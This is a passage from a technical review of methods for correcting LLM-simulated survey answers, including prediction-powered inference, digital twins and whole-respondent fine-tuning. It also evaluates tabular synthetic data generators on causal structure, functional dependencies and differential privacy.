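| Llama, European survey | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.485 | 0.662 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, health | 0.396 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.396 | 0.525 | 0.157 | 0.115 |
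| Llama, health | 0.517 | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.428 | 0.637 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Qwen, work | 0.226 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.376 | 0.423 | 0.032 | 0.124 |
| Llama, work | 0.252 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.418 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.354 |

The full correction reduced correlation error and increased marginal error in every case. The single multiplier reduced correlation error 93–101% as much, although it contains no information about particular pairs of variables.

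Requests for ten respondents mostly inflate the correlations but keep their order, so dividing them all by the same number can remove much of the error. Suppose three human correlations are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the generated ones are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.95. The average error is 0.42. Dividing the generated correlations by 3 gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.32, and reduces the average error to 0.02.

In the original European experiment, Robinson used the human answers to find the best multiplier for each set of correlations. After this scaling, the remaining error was about 0.10 for both one-person and ten-person data. The two sets of correlations therefore had about equally accurate patterns and differed mainly in strength. A researcher without human data could not choose this multiplier.

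Correlation error can also fall when a correction damages the pattern of correlations. On the health data, a version with a target of zero correlation between every pair of variables had the lowest error, at 0.149 for Qwen and 0.135 for Llama. But for Qwen, its match with the human pattern was only 0.45, compared with 0.87 for the full correction. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn of the opposite problem, where the pattern matches but all the correlations are too strong. They recommend reporting the level of the correlations alongside any measure of their pattern.

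Lower correlation error did not reliably improve regressions either. On the work data, Robinson predicted wages from weekly hours and weeks worked. The full correction cut Qwen's correlation error by two-thirds, but the average error of its regression coefficients rose from 0.032 to 0.124.

The new marginals seem largely responsible for the regression error, because regression coefficients also depend on the variables' spread. Switching to the one-person marginals without step 4 raised the error to 0.185. A version of the single multiplier that kept the original ten-person values had an error of only 0.027.

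Robinson also applied the full correction while keeping the marginals fixed, by redistributing the original values among people in the same group. Correlation error still fell in 17 of 18 runs, but average regression error rose in two of the six combinations of model and survey.

The correction may not save any money. Robinson planned to fit it using as many one-person answers as there were ten-person answers to correct, and a researcher who had already paid for the one-person answers could use them directly.

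## Correcting simulated surveys with a small human sample

Robinson's correction used no human answers, so it could not find the true strength of the correlations. A researcher who can afford to interview a few hundred people can do better by simulating those same people, comparing each simulated answer with the real one, and using the differences to correct a much larger simulation.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with the common practice of checking a model against human data in one study and trusting it in the next. They argue that a good match in one setting cannot rule out systematic errors in another. GPT-5.2's uneven performance across survey topics supports their argument.

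### Estimating an average

The main method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which treats simulated answers as predictions of real ones. The researcher needs a large sample of profiles with simulated answers, and a small sample of people with both simulated and real answers. The estimate of the population average is

average simulated answer in the large sample + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the small sample.

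Suppose 68% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 200 people the researcher interviewed, 52% support it, but 70% of their simulated versions do. The corrected estimate is 68 + (52 − 70) = 50%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Let μ be the true population average and *m* the average the model would give if it simulated the whole population. If both samples are random, the first term averages *m* and the second averages μ − *m*, so their sum averages μ. The proof requires that both samples come from the same population and that the model did not learn from the answers in the small sample. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) stress the first requirement in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*.

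The sum can be rearranged as 52 + (68 − 70), where the term in parentheses is the simulation's adjustment to the human average. The model predicted 2 points more support among the 200 interviewees than in the large sample, which suggests that the interviewees happened to be slightly more supportive than the population. The estimate therefore falls from 52 to 50. A model that gave everyone the same answer would make no adjustment, even if that answer equalled the population average.

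When predictions are poor, it is better to make only part of this adjustment:

estimate = human average + *w* × (simulated average in the large sample − simulated average in the small sample).

Setting the weight *w* to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 removes the model's contribution. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a way to choose the weight automatically from the data.

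### How many people a simulation is worth

If the large sample is big enough for its own sampling error not to matter, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (real answer − *w* × simulated answer) divided by *n*, the number of humans. The best weight is the slope from regressing real answers on simulated ones. With that weight, the variance is

σ² × (1 − r²) / *n*,

where σ² is the variance of the real answers and r is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people. A plain average of the human answers has a variance of σ²/*n*. The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of people who would give the same precision in an ordinary survey, is therefore *n*/(1 − r²). For 200 humans it is:

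| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of simulated people. With only 200 in the large sample, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 200 humans worth 229 instead of 267. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for planning a study: the number of humans needed falls by a fraction of about r², or 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 4% at 0.2.

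The precision of the corrected estimate also depends on the weight given to the simulated answers. If they vary as much as the real answers and correlate with them at 0.2, a weight of 1 makes a survey of 200 people only as precise as a survey of 125 people alone, so the researcher would do better to discard the simulation. At that weight, the simulation improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5.

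People's inconsistency limits how much simulated answers can improve the estimate. If the test–retest reliability of an answer is 0.7, a model that knew everyone's stable opinion perfectly would still correlate with their answers at √0.7, or about 0.84. The 200 humans would then give an estimate as precise as 667 humans would alone, and adding more simulated people would not make it more precise.

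The value of a simulation therefore depends on how well it predicts differences between people, not on how closely it matches the average. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the gold standard and simulated ones as "potentially informative observations", and use a correlation of this kind to measure how interchangeable the two are. Van Loon and Kanopka's software guide gives a budget example using invented data, in which the correlations are about 0.64 and 0.77, well above what most simulations achieve. With $5,000 to spend on an experiment, at $5 per human and one cent per prediction, the best design still spends 97% of the money on humans.

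### Correcting regression coefficients

The same idea extends to relationships between variables. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover a broad family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. For linear regression with a weight of 1, the method amounts to three steps:

1. Regress the simulated answers on the predictors in the large sample.
2. In the small sample, subtract each person's simulated answer from the real one, and regress these differences on the same predictors.
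3. Add the two sets of coefficients.

Suppose simulated Republicans rate the Democratic Party 45 points lower than simulated Democrats do, while the real gap is 30 points. Regressing the differences on party gives a coefficient of about +15, and −45 + 15 = −30. This works because a real answer is the simulated answer plus the difference, and linear regression coefficients add up in the same way. (The published estimator solves a single equation for both parts, but approaches the same value as the samples grow.)

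When estimating the gap between parties, the gain in precision depends on how strongly predictions correlate with human answers within each party, rather than across the whole sample. This is because the gap is calculated from a separate average for each party. Predictions that are accurate only because they reflect each person's party would add no precision here. Simulated answers often depend heavily on party, so PPI may be least useful for the coefficients of greatest interest to political scientists.

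### Tests with 74 and 100 people

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction of averages on three questions from American surveys. These asked about food eaten in the past day (converted to calories), living standards compared with one's parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used four language models, either prompting them or *fine-tuning* them, which means continuing a model's training on examples of the task. They then corrected each simulation with 100 human answers. The table gives averages over the three questions:

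| Source of simulated answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight of 1 | Effective sample size, weight of 1 | Error, best weight | Effective sample size, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 68 | 4.3% | 104 |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 64 | 5.4% | 107 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 63 | 2.8% | 102 |
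| Fine-tuning on a separate set of opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 57 | 3.5% | 101 |

The human answers account for nearly all of the fall in error from around 50% to 5%. A plain average of 100 randomly chosen people is already unbiased, and the best weights on the simulated answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. The simulations added the equivalent of one to seven people. The best single result was 14 extra people, for calorie intake with personas, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers.

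*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller human sample. It drew on a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about Covid-19, half of them false, on a four-point scale. The researchers randomly chose 74 respondents as the pilot sample and simulated the other 1,392.

The real average rating of the false claims was 2.04. Four prompted simulations gave averages of 1.77, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.06. Correction moved all four to 2.11 or 2.12, which made the worst simulation more accurate and the other three less accurate. Since the corrected figures were nearly the same whatever the model had predicted, they probably reflect the average of the 74 pilot respondents, including its chance error. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples, but a single small sample can still make a good prediction less accurate.

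### How well simulations predict individuals

Choi and colleagues also measured how well simulations predicted each person's score, defined as the difference between their average ratings of true and false claims. Across six methods, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.37. The highest correlation came from a small model fine-tuned on the pilot sample. At that level, combining simulated responses with a sample of 200 people would give about the same precision as surveying 232 people without simulation.

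Two of the other methods show why matching the distribution is a poor guide to a simulation's value. In the first, the prompt included five pilot respondents as examples, and the model produced all 36 ratings at once. In the second, the prompt had no examples, and the model produced one rating at a time. The first method matched the overall distribution of scores better, with an error of 0.23 against 0.48, but its correlation with individual scores was lower, at 0.18 against 0.31. By the formula, adding the first simulation to a sample of 200 humans would give an effective sample size of 207, while adding the second would give 221.

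A *digital twin* is a model that receives a large amount of information about one real person, which might make its predictions much better. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this so far. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

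| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. More information barely improved accuracy but raised the correlation. At a correlation of 0.197, a sample of 200 humans with twins is as informative as 208 humans without them. Other models, temperatures and ways of presenting the information raised the average correlation to 0.232 at most, equivalent to 211 humans. Correlations varied by outcome. For one question about feeling a lack of control, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, which would increase the equivalent sample from 202 humans to 289.

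Accuracy and correlation can diverge because they are sensitive to different errors. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, and digital twins might answer 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point per person, but only the twins reproduce the two-point difference between the people. The twins' answers are much more useful for PPI because their constant one-point error cancels.

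The correlation reported for agents built from two-hour interviews was far higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across questions for each person. Much of such a correlation can come from predicting which statements are more popular, without capturing how people differ.

### Fine-tuning on whole respondents

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects one estimate at a time, so a researcher who wants a different regression must apply it again. It does not produce a corrected set of respondents. Training a model on human answers could in principle correct the simulated respondents themselves, but the usual approach trains on one question at a time. The model can then learn how often each group gives each answer, but not which answers come from the same person.

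Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, published a method in September 2026 that learns the marginals and the dependence structure separately:

1. Fine-tune one model on single questions, so that it learns the distribution of answers to each.
2. Fine-tune a second model on real people's complete questionnaires. It predicts each answer from the profile and the person's earlier answers, with the questions in random order.
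3. Have the second model generate 16 complete questionnaires for each profile.
4. Within each population group, give some questionnaires more weight and others less until the distribution of answers to every question matches the first model's, then sample questionnaires by weight.

The last step keeps or drops whole questionnaires without editing any answers. In the ideal case, it can change the marginals without changing one part of the dependence structure, the odds ratio between any two answers when the others are held fixed.

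In the main test, the models learned from 28,268 respondents' answers to nine questions about personal values in the European Social Survey. The researchers tested them on other questions, other countries or both. They compared the method with single-question fine-tuning on two measures, the error in Cronbach's alpha and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for combinations of answers within a scale:

| Test, using a Qwen model | Alpha error, single questions | Alpha error, whole respondents | Divergence, single questions | Divergence, whole respondents |
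|---|---|---|---|---|
| New countries | 0.493 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| New questions | 0.363 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| New questions and countries | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| New questions, 1,000 training respondents | 0.406 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

For individual questions, the two methods diverged from the human answers by the same amount in every row, to three decimals, so the improvement was almost entirely in the relationships between answers. The run with 1,000 respondents suggests that a model can learn these relationships from a fairly small survey, although its test sample was also smaller. The errors are still well above sampling noise. Two random samples of real people differed in alpha by 0.007 on average, about a tenth of the method's error on new questions.

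The method helped much less with differences between groups. When Huang and colleagues changed a profile's education, age or place of residence, the resulting shifts in average answers were off by 0.164 points with this method, compared with 0.169 with single-question fine-tuning and 0.262 without fine-tuning. Both measures in the table also concern questions on the same scale, so they do not show whether the method reproduces links between different subjects, such as values and income.

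### Filling in one missing variable

A less ambitious use keeps real respondents and has a model supply one variable the survey did not measure. Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, tested this on a large Chinese survey from 2022. They hid a variable, such as weekly working hours, had a model estimate it for each worker, and used the estimates to predict job satisfaction. Their regressions separate the association among workers within the same occupation from the association between occupation averages.

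With detailed information about each job, the model recovered the association between working hours and satisfaction both within and between occupations. Within occupations, a standard deviation more hours went with satisfaction 0.135 standard deviations lower in the real data, and 0.136 or 0.129 lower with the estimated hours, depending on the prompt. Between occupations, the coefficient was −0.247 in the real data and −0.256 or −0.257 with the estimated hours. A single score for each occupation, a common way to use AI for such measurements, cannot detect the within-occupation association because it gives everyone in an occupation the same value.

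The result depended on the inputs, which for working hours included income, contract status, night shifts and weekend work. When the prompt contained only occupation and basic demographics, the correlation between estimated and real values within occupations, averaged over four variables, fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The correlation between estimated and real occupational averages fell less, from 0.93 to 0.53. Checking only group averages would therefore have made the estimates look much better than they were for individuals.

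Estimates were also worse when several related variables were missing together. With all four hidden, the coefficient for hours within occupations shrank from −0.138 to about −0.09, and the one for computer use fell from 0.041 to 0.010 with one prompt and −0.011 with the other. The correlations with full information, up to 0.98 for management duties, are surprisingly high for estimates made from other facts about a job, so the favourable results need to be replicated on other surveys.

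### Biased samples, small groups and new questions

All these methods take their information about relationships from human data, so they have the same limits as that data. PPI needs a random sample from the target population, and many convenient samples, such as the one in the Lithuanian workplace survey, are not random.

Suppose support for a policy is 5 points higher among people who agree to an interview than in the population. If nothing in their profiles explains the difference, the estimate stays 5 points too high, and adding simulated people only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the profiles do explain it and the model predicts the full difference, a weight of 1 removes the error. But the formula for the best weight assumes that the sample is random, so it can give a weight of 0.2, typical of the tests above, which removes only 1 of the 5 points.

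A single correction can also make the results worse for part of the population. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to a fine-tuned model of calorie intake, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which pooling good predictions for some kinds of people with bad ones for others can make the overall estimate less precise.

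Correcting each group separately requires enough people in each. A sample of 200 contains about 20 members of a group that makes up 10% of the population. Adding a simulation whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs gives only the precision of about 21 people. Fine-tuning has the same problem. In the Korean study, the best model scored 0.85 at reproducing the correlations between personal traits and the ability to tell true claims from false, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among conservatives it scored 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.65. Conservatives made up 15% of the simulated respondents, so the pilot sample probably included about 11 of them.

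PPI needs human answers to each new question, because a model's error on one question is a poor guide to its error on the next. Fine-tuning can extend to new questions, but how far is uncertain. In the European values test, the new questions came from the same questionnaire as the old ones, yet the divergence for combinations of answers was still more than twice as high as for familiar questions in new countries. Krsteski and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on 3,229 American opinion questions and tested it on questions less similar to its training data. Without correction, its average answers were off by 45% and 33% on the two opinion questions and by 181% on calorie intake.

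## Thirteen tabular generators tested on known causal structures

Like fine-tuned survey models, tabular generators learn relationships from real data, but they work with tables of any kind, such as hospital records or loan applications. Checking what they have learned is hard because nobody knows the full causal structure behind most real tables. TabStruct, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, therefore includes six datasets sampled from expert-validated causal structures, alongside 23 ordinary datasets.

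### How the generators work

The benchmark covers 13 generators. These are the main families:

- *Interpolation*: SMOTE picks a real row and one of its nearest neighbours, then creates a new row at a random point between them.
- *Adversarial networks*: CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other tries to tell those rows from real ones.
- *Autoencoders*: TVAE compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the row from them. To make new rows, it starts from random numbers instead.
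- *Diffusion models*: TabDDPM adds noise to real rows step by step and trains a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into new rows. TabSyn does this with compressed rows, and TabDiff is a more recent variant for tables that mix numbers and categories.
- *Language models*: GReaT writes each row as a sentence, such as "age is 42, income is 30,000", and fine-tunes a small language model to write more sentences like it.

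The rest include a Bayesian network, which tries to learn a graph of the links between columns, and a generator based on random forests.

### Two balls under gravity

Jiang and colleagues illustrate structure with a table about two balls, A and B, made of the same material. Its columns are density, volume, the two masses, the distance between the balls, and the two forces on ball A, one from the Earth and one from ball B. By Newton's law, the Earth's pull depends only on A's mass. B's pull is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance.

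Across all rows, B's mass is correlated with the Earth's pull on A because a denser material makes both balls heavier, but B has no effect on that pull. Among rows where A has the same mass, the correlation disappears, so the two columns are conditionally independent given A's mass.

By contrast, the columns for B's mass and the distance are independent overall but become dependent when A's mass and the pull between the balls are fixed. A heavier B must then be further away to keep the pull the same.

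A generator can break these rules while producing plausible columns. In this example, SMOTE's rows kept the relationships needed to predict the pull between the balls but violated most of the physical laws. One reason is that a point halfway between two valid rows may not be valid. If the masses stay the same and the distance is 1 in one row and 3 in the other, the forces are 1 and 0.11 in suitable units. The halfway row has a distance of 2 and a force of 0.56, but the correct force at that distance is 0.25. Nearest neighbours are usually closer together, so the typical error is smaller.

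### Two scores for structure

When the causal structure is known, it implies a list of statements about the columns. Some say that two columns are independent once certain others are fixed. Others say that the two are still dependent when fewer columns are fixed. The second kind is necessary because a table of completely unrelated columns would satisfy every statement of independence. TabStruct tests each statement on the generated data at the 1% significance level and calculates

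conditional-independence score = statements that the test does not reject / all statements.

The *global* version uses every statement. A *local* version uses only the independence statements that involve the column a user wants to predict.

Real tables rarely come with such a list, so Jiang and colleagues propose a substitute called *global utility*. They take each column in turn, train predictors for it on the other columns, and test them on real rows. For a categorical column, the utility is

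U = accuracy after training on generated data / accuracy after training on real data.

For a numerical column, U is the prediction error after training on real data divided by the error after training on generated data. In both cases, 1 means that the generated data are as useful as real data. Global utility is the average over all *k* columns:

global utility = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U*ₖ*) / *k*.

The usual check trains a model on synthetic data and tests it on real data, which measures U only for the target column. If a generator scored 0.98 on the target of a ten-column table and 0.60 on each of the other columns, the usual check would give 0.98, while global utility would be 0.64.

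### Good predictions from the wrong structure

The table shows average results for seven of the generators and the Bayesian network. Jiang and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the best result on a dataset is 1 and the worst is 0. A score of 0.30 therefore shows where a result falls between the worst and the best, not that 30% of the statements held.

| | Column shapes | Predicting the target | Global structure | Global utility | Global utility, 23 real datasets |
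|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian network | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| CTGAN | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| TVAE | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TabDDPM | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| TabSyn | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TabDiff | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GReaT | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

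SMOTE was the best of the 13 generators at predicting the target, but was well behind the diffusion models on global structure. TabDDPM did better on global structure than on predicting the target. Across generators and datasets, global structure had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with predicting the target, but 0.84 with global utility.

How closely a generator matched individual columns was also a poor guide to how well it preserved the relationships between them. SMOTE and the Bayesian network matched individual columns most closely, while TabSyn, which scored highest for structure, was mediocre on columns.

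The correlation of 0.84 was measured on a handful of causal structures and is not guaranteed to hold for others. A table can also have high global utility yet violate some conditional independences, because a predictor can be accurate while using a column it does not need.

The ranking of generators is less settled than the table suggests. Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik tested nine generators on seven datasets in an earlier version of the benchmark, *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025). TabDDPM did badly on classification data, scoring 24 out of 100 for global structure, behind TVAE at 64 and GReaT at 45. It also reproduced column shapes poorly, so it may simply have trained badly on those datasets.

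### Why the order of columns matters

Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of diffusion models to how they are trained. The network receives a row with noise in its columns and is trained to restore them together, using what remains of each column to help restore the others. It therefore learns to predict each column from the rest, without needing to put the columns in order.

A language model generates columns one at a time, sampling each value from its distribution given the earlier values. An early column's value cannot depend on later ones, which makes the relationships between them harder to learn. GReaT shuffles the columns during training to avoid favouring one order, but it still scored low on structure.

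In theory, any order works, because multiplying the exact conditional distributions gives the exact joint distribution. Order matters when the model has learned those distributions imperfectly. Suppose X and Y are independent, each with a variance of 1, and Z = X + Y. A generator that follows the causal order draws X and Y separately and then adds them, so X and Y are sure to be independent. If Z comes first, the generator must draw Z with a variance of 2, set X = Z/2 + E, where E is noise with a variance of 0.5, and then set Y = Z − X = Z/2 − E. The covariance of X and Y is

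variance of Z / 4 − variance of E = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

This works only because the two terms cancel. If the model learns a noise variance of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the covariance is −0.2 and the correlation is −0.17, so an error in one conditional distribution makes two unrelated columns correlated.

Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, produced this effect in a real generator. TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained on about 130 million artificial tables. It takes a new table as context, without further training, and can generate similar rows one column at a time. The researchers built a table with four columns in which one column, like Z, was a common effect of two unrelated ones. They then compared three ways of generating it:

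| Average correlation between the two unrelated columns | 20 real rows | 500 real rows |
|---|---|---|
| Original column order | −0.150 | −0.028 |
| Causes before effects | −0.018 | −0.003 |
| Causes before effects, each column generated from its direct causes only | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The noise in this table was almost zero, which made the problem unusually easy to see, but generating each column from its direct causes also helped on other data. Across seven datasets and five sample sizes, it significantly reduced the error in the correlation matrix in 24 of 35 settings and increased it in two. Part of the improvement came just from placing causes before effects. When the columns were already in that order, restricting each one to its direct causes still helped in 20 settings and did no significant harm in any.

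These gains depend on knowing the causal graph. When Tugnoli and colleagues used a standard algorithm to discover the graph from the same small samples, the error did not fall significantly in any of the 35 settings and rose in seven. Using only the true arrows that point into common effects reduced the error in 15 settings and increased it in three. A wrong arrow can be worse than none because the generator then omits a real cause or generates a cause from its effect.

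### Building a generator around a causal graph

Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *TabSCM*, build the causal graph into the generator itself:

1. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the real table and turn its output into a graph in which every link has a direction.
2. For columns without causes, learn the marginal distribution.
3. For every other column, train a separate model that predicts its distribution from its direct causes. Numerical columns get a small diffusion model and categorical columns get boosted decision trees.
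4. Generate the columns in causal order.

Jacob and colleagues compared TabSCM with eight other generators on seven public datasets. Their correlation error combines differences in correlations for numerical columns with differences in cross-tables for the rest. These are the results, in percent, for TabSCM and its two strongest rivals:

| | Adult income | Beijing air quality | Diabetes | Home equity credit | California housing | Indian loans | Telescope signals |
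|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabSCM | 5.12 | 3.89 | 6.75 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 6.62 | 2.79 |
| TabSyn | 1.94 | 3.48 | 4.65 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 11.7 | 0.75 |
| TabDiff | 1.59 | 2.94 | 3.95 | 1.93 | 3.0 | 8.83 | 0.81 |

TabSCM had the lowest error on two datasets, but its lead on one of them, the housing data, is too small to matter. On the income data, its error was more than three times TabDiff's. So using a causal graph did not consistently improve pairwise relationships. These scores cannot show whether it improved the causal structure, which is unknown for these tables.

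TabSCM's clearest advantage was speed. It trained in 7 minutes on the income data, compared with 37 for TabSyn and 394 for TabDiff, because it fits many small models instead of one large one. The separate models also let a user inspect how the generator produces each column, or set one column's value and generate data that shows the effects.

As in the TabPFN experiments, results depended on the discovered graph. On the telescope data, changing two settings of one discovery algorithm raised TabSCM's correlation error from 3% to 11%. This dependence may also explain the Bayesian network's weak score in TabStruct. Jiang and colleagues note that discovery algorithms often struggle with more than ten columns, and their datasets have up to 145.

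### When one column fixes another

Some relationships in a table allow no exceptions. In the income data, each level of education has a code number, so the level determines the number. This is a *functional dependency*, which means that any two rows with the same value in one column must have the same value in the other. A weaker kind of rule only excludes some combinations, such as a male patient who is pregnant.

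In *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data*, Umesh, Schultz and colleagues (2024) tested seven generators on five datasets, two of which contained functional dependencies. A table of 377 migraine patients had 136, and a table of 3,048 Airbnb users had 32. NextConvGeN, which generates rows by blending similar real ones, preserved nine of the migraine dependencies and none of the Airbnb ones. TabDDPM preserved four migraine dependencies and 17 Airbnb ones. TabuLa, a language model, preserved no migraine dependencies and 13 Airbnb ones. CTGAN and TVAE preserved none in either table.

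This count is strict, since a single contradictory row breaks a dependency. Jacob and colleagues instead measured the share of rows that broke the education rule, which was 55% for CTGAN, 0.38% for TabDDPM, 0.22% for TabDiff and zero for TabSCM. At TabDDPM's rate, a table of 3,000 rows would contain about 11 violations. A strict count would record the dependency as lost, but the violations would affect few analyses. CTGAN's errors would ruin any analysis that used both columns. Also, some of the 136 dependencies among 377 patients may be coincidences that a good generator should not reproduce.

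Language models did better on rules that follow from the meaning of words. GReaT gave a husband or wife the wrong sex in 0.01% of rows, compared with 1.6% for TabDiff and 0.07% in the real data. But GReaT did poorly on global structure in TabStruct, where the meaning of words does not help a model learn relationships such as how strongly income depends on age.

A generator can also introduce dependencies that the real data lacks. When a column had one dominant category, TVAE sometimes gave every row the same value in that column. Every other column then trivially determines it. In the migraine data, 154 of the 272 ordered pairs of columns appeared functionally dependent for this reason.

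A year later, the same group proposed a fix in *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (Umesh, Schultz and colleagues, 2025). Their method first uses any generator to produce only the columns that do not depend on others. It then fills in the dependent columns by rule, so that each level of education always has its correct code.

They tested the repair on four artificial tables with known rules. The hardest had 100 rows, 15 columns and 40 functional dependencies:

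| Functional dependencies preserved | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0% | 70% |
| GReaT | 0% | 70% |
| TVAE | 0% | 15% |
| NextConvGeN | 33% | 70% |
| TabuLa | 73% | 93% |

The repair does not fix errors in the columns it starts from. TVAE improved little because it failed to produce some categories, and a rule cannot restore values that depend on a missing category. On two easier tables, NextConvGeN preserved every dependency without the repair but only 75% and 86% with it, because it produced duplicate patient numbers. The independent columns in these tests were unrelated to each other, so the tests do not show whether the method preserves ordinary correlations.

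### Small groups in private data

Hospitals and statistical agencies often want generated data that reveal nothing about any one person. A generator satisfies *differential privacy*, a precise version of this goal, if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Meeting this standard requires adding random noise.

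*AIM* (2022), which introduced a leading private generator of the same name, describes the usual approach as select, measure and generate. The generator selects some cross-tables of the real data, such as age by income, adds noise to their counts, and then produces rows that fit the noisy counts. This literature calls these tables marginals, so a *two-way marginal* is the joint distribution of two columns. According to *Where to Intervene?* (2026), generators of this kind consistently beat private neural networks in recent benchmarks on tabular data.

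For the last step, AIM uses Private-PGM, which fits a graphical model that links columns only if they appear in the same measured table or are connected through a chain of such tables. Unconnected columns come out independent, as in a maximum-entropy distribution, so the choice of tables determines which relationships the synthetic data can preserve.

*Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation* (2024) explains that tables with few columns have a better ratio of signal to noise than those with many columns and low counts. Noise of about 20 people hardly matters in a cell of 5,000, but it exceeds the whole count in a cell of 15. AIM therefore penalises large tables, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that the penalty grows when the privacy budget is tight. But to learn how education affects income among Black women, a generator needs a four-column table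 of education, income, race and sex. Relationships specific to a small group are therefore among the first to be lost.

In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Private Synthetic Data* (2011), Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved that no efficient algorithm can always produce differentially private rows that approximately preserve every two-way marginal. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Publishing noisy versions of all the two-way tables is easy, but it is hard to find a set of rows that agrees with all of them at once. The result concerns the worst possible tables, so generators can still perform well on ordinary ones, but they must rely on favourable data, accept long running times or give up some relationships.

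Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, measured which groups bear the loss. They used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each group, they calculated the total variation distance between real and generated two-way tables, averaged over pairs of columns and multiplied by 100:

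| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| AIM without privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Separate AIM models, ε = 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Separate AIM models, ε = 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Separate AIM models without privacy noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

With a single model for everyone, the error for Black people was about three times that for white people. The gap was even wider without privacy noise, so the noise cannot be the main reason. A single model tends to learn the relationships that hold for the majority. Without noise, fitting a separate model to each group removed about three-quarters of the error for Black men and women. Even a perfect generator would show a somewhat larger error for them, because tables based on fewer people vary more by chance.

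At ε = 1, separate models barely helped, because each had to learn from noisy counts of fewer people. They also made prediction worse for the smaller groups. Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income level and scored them on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training on data from a single AIM model instead of real data lowered scores by about 2 points for Black men and women. Using data from separate models lowered them by 2.6 and 2.7 points.

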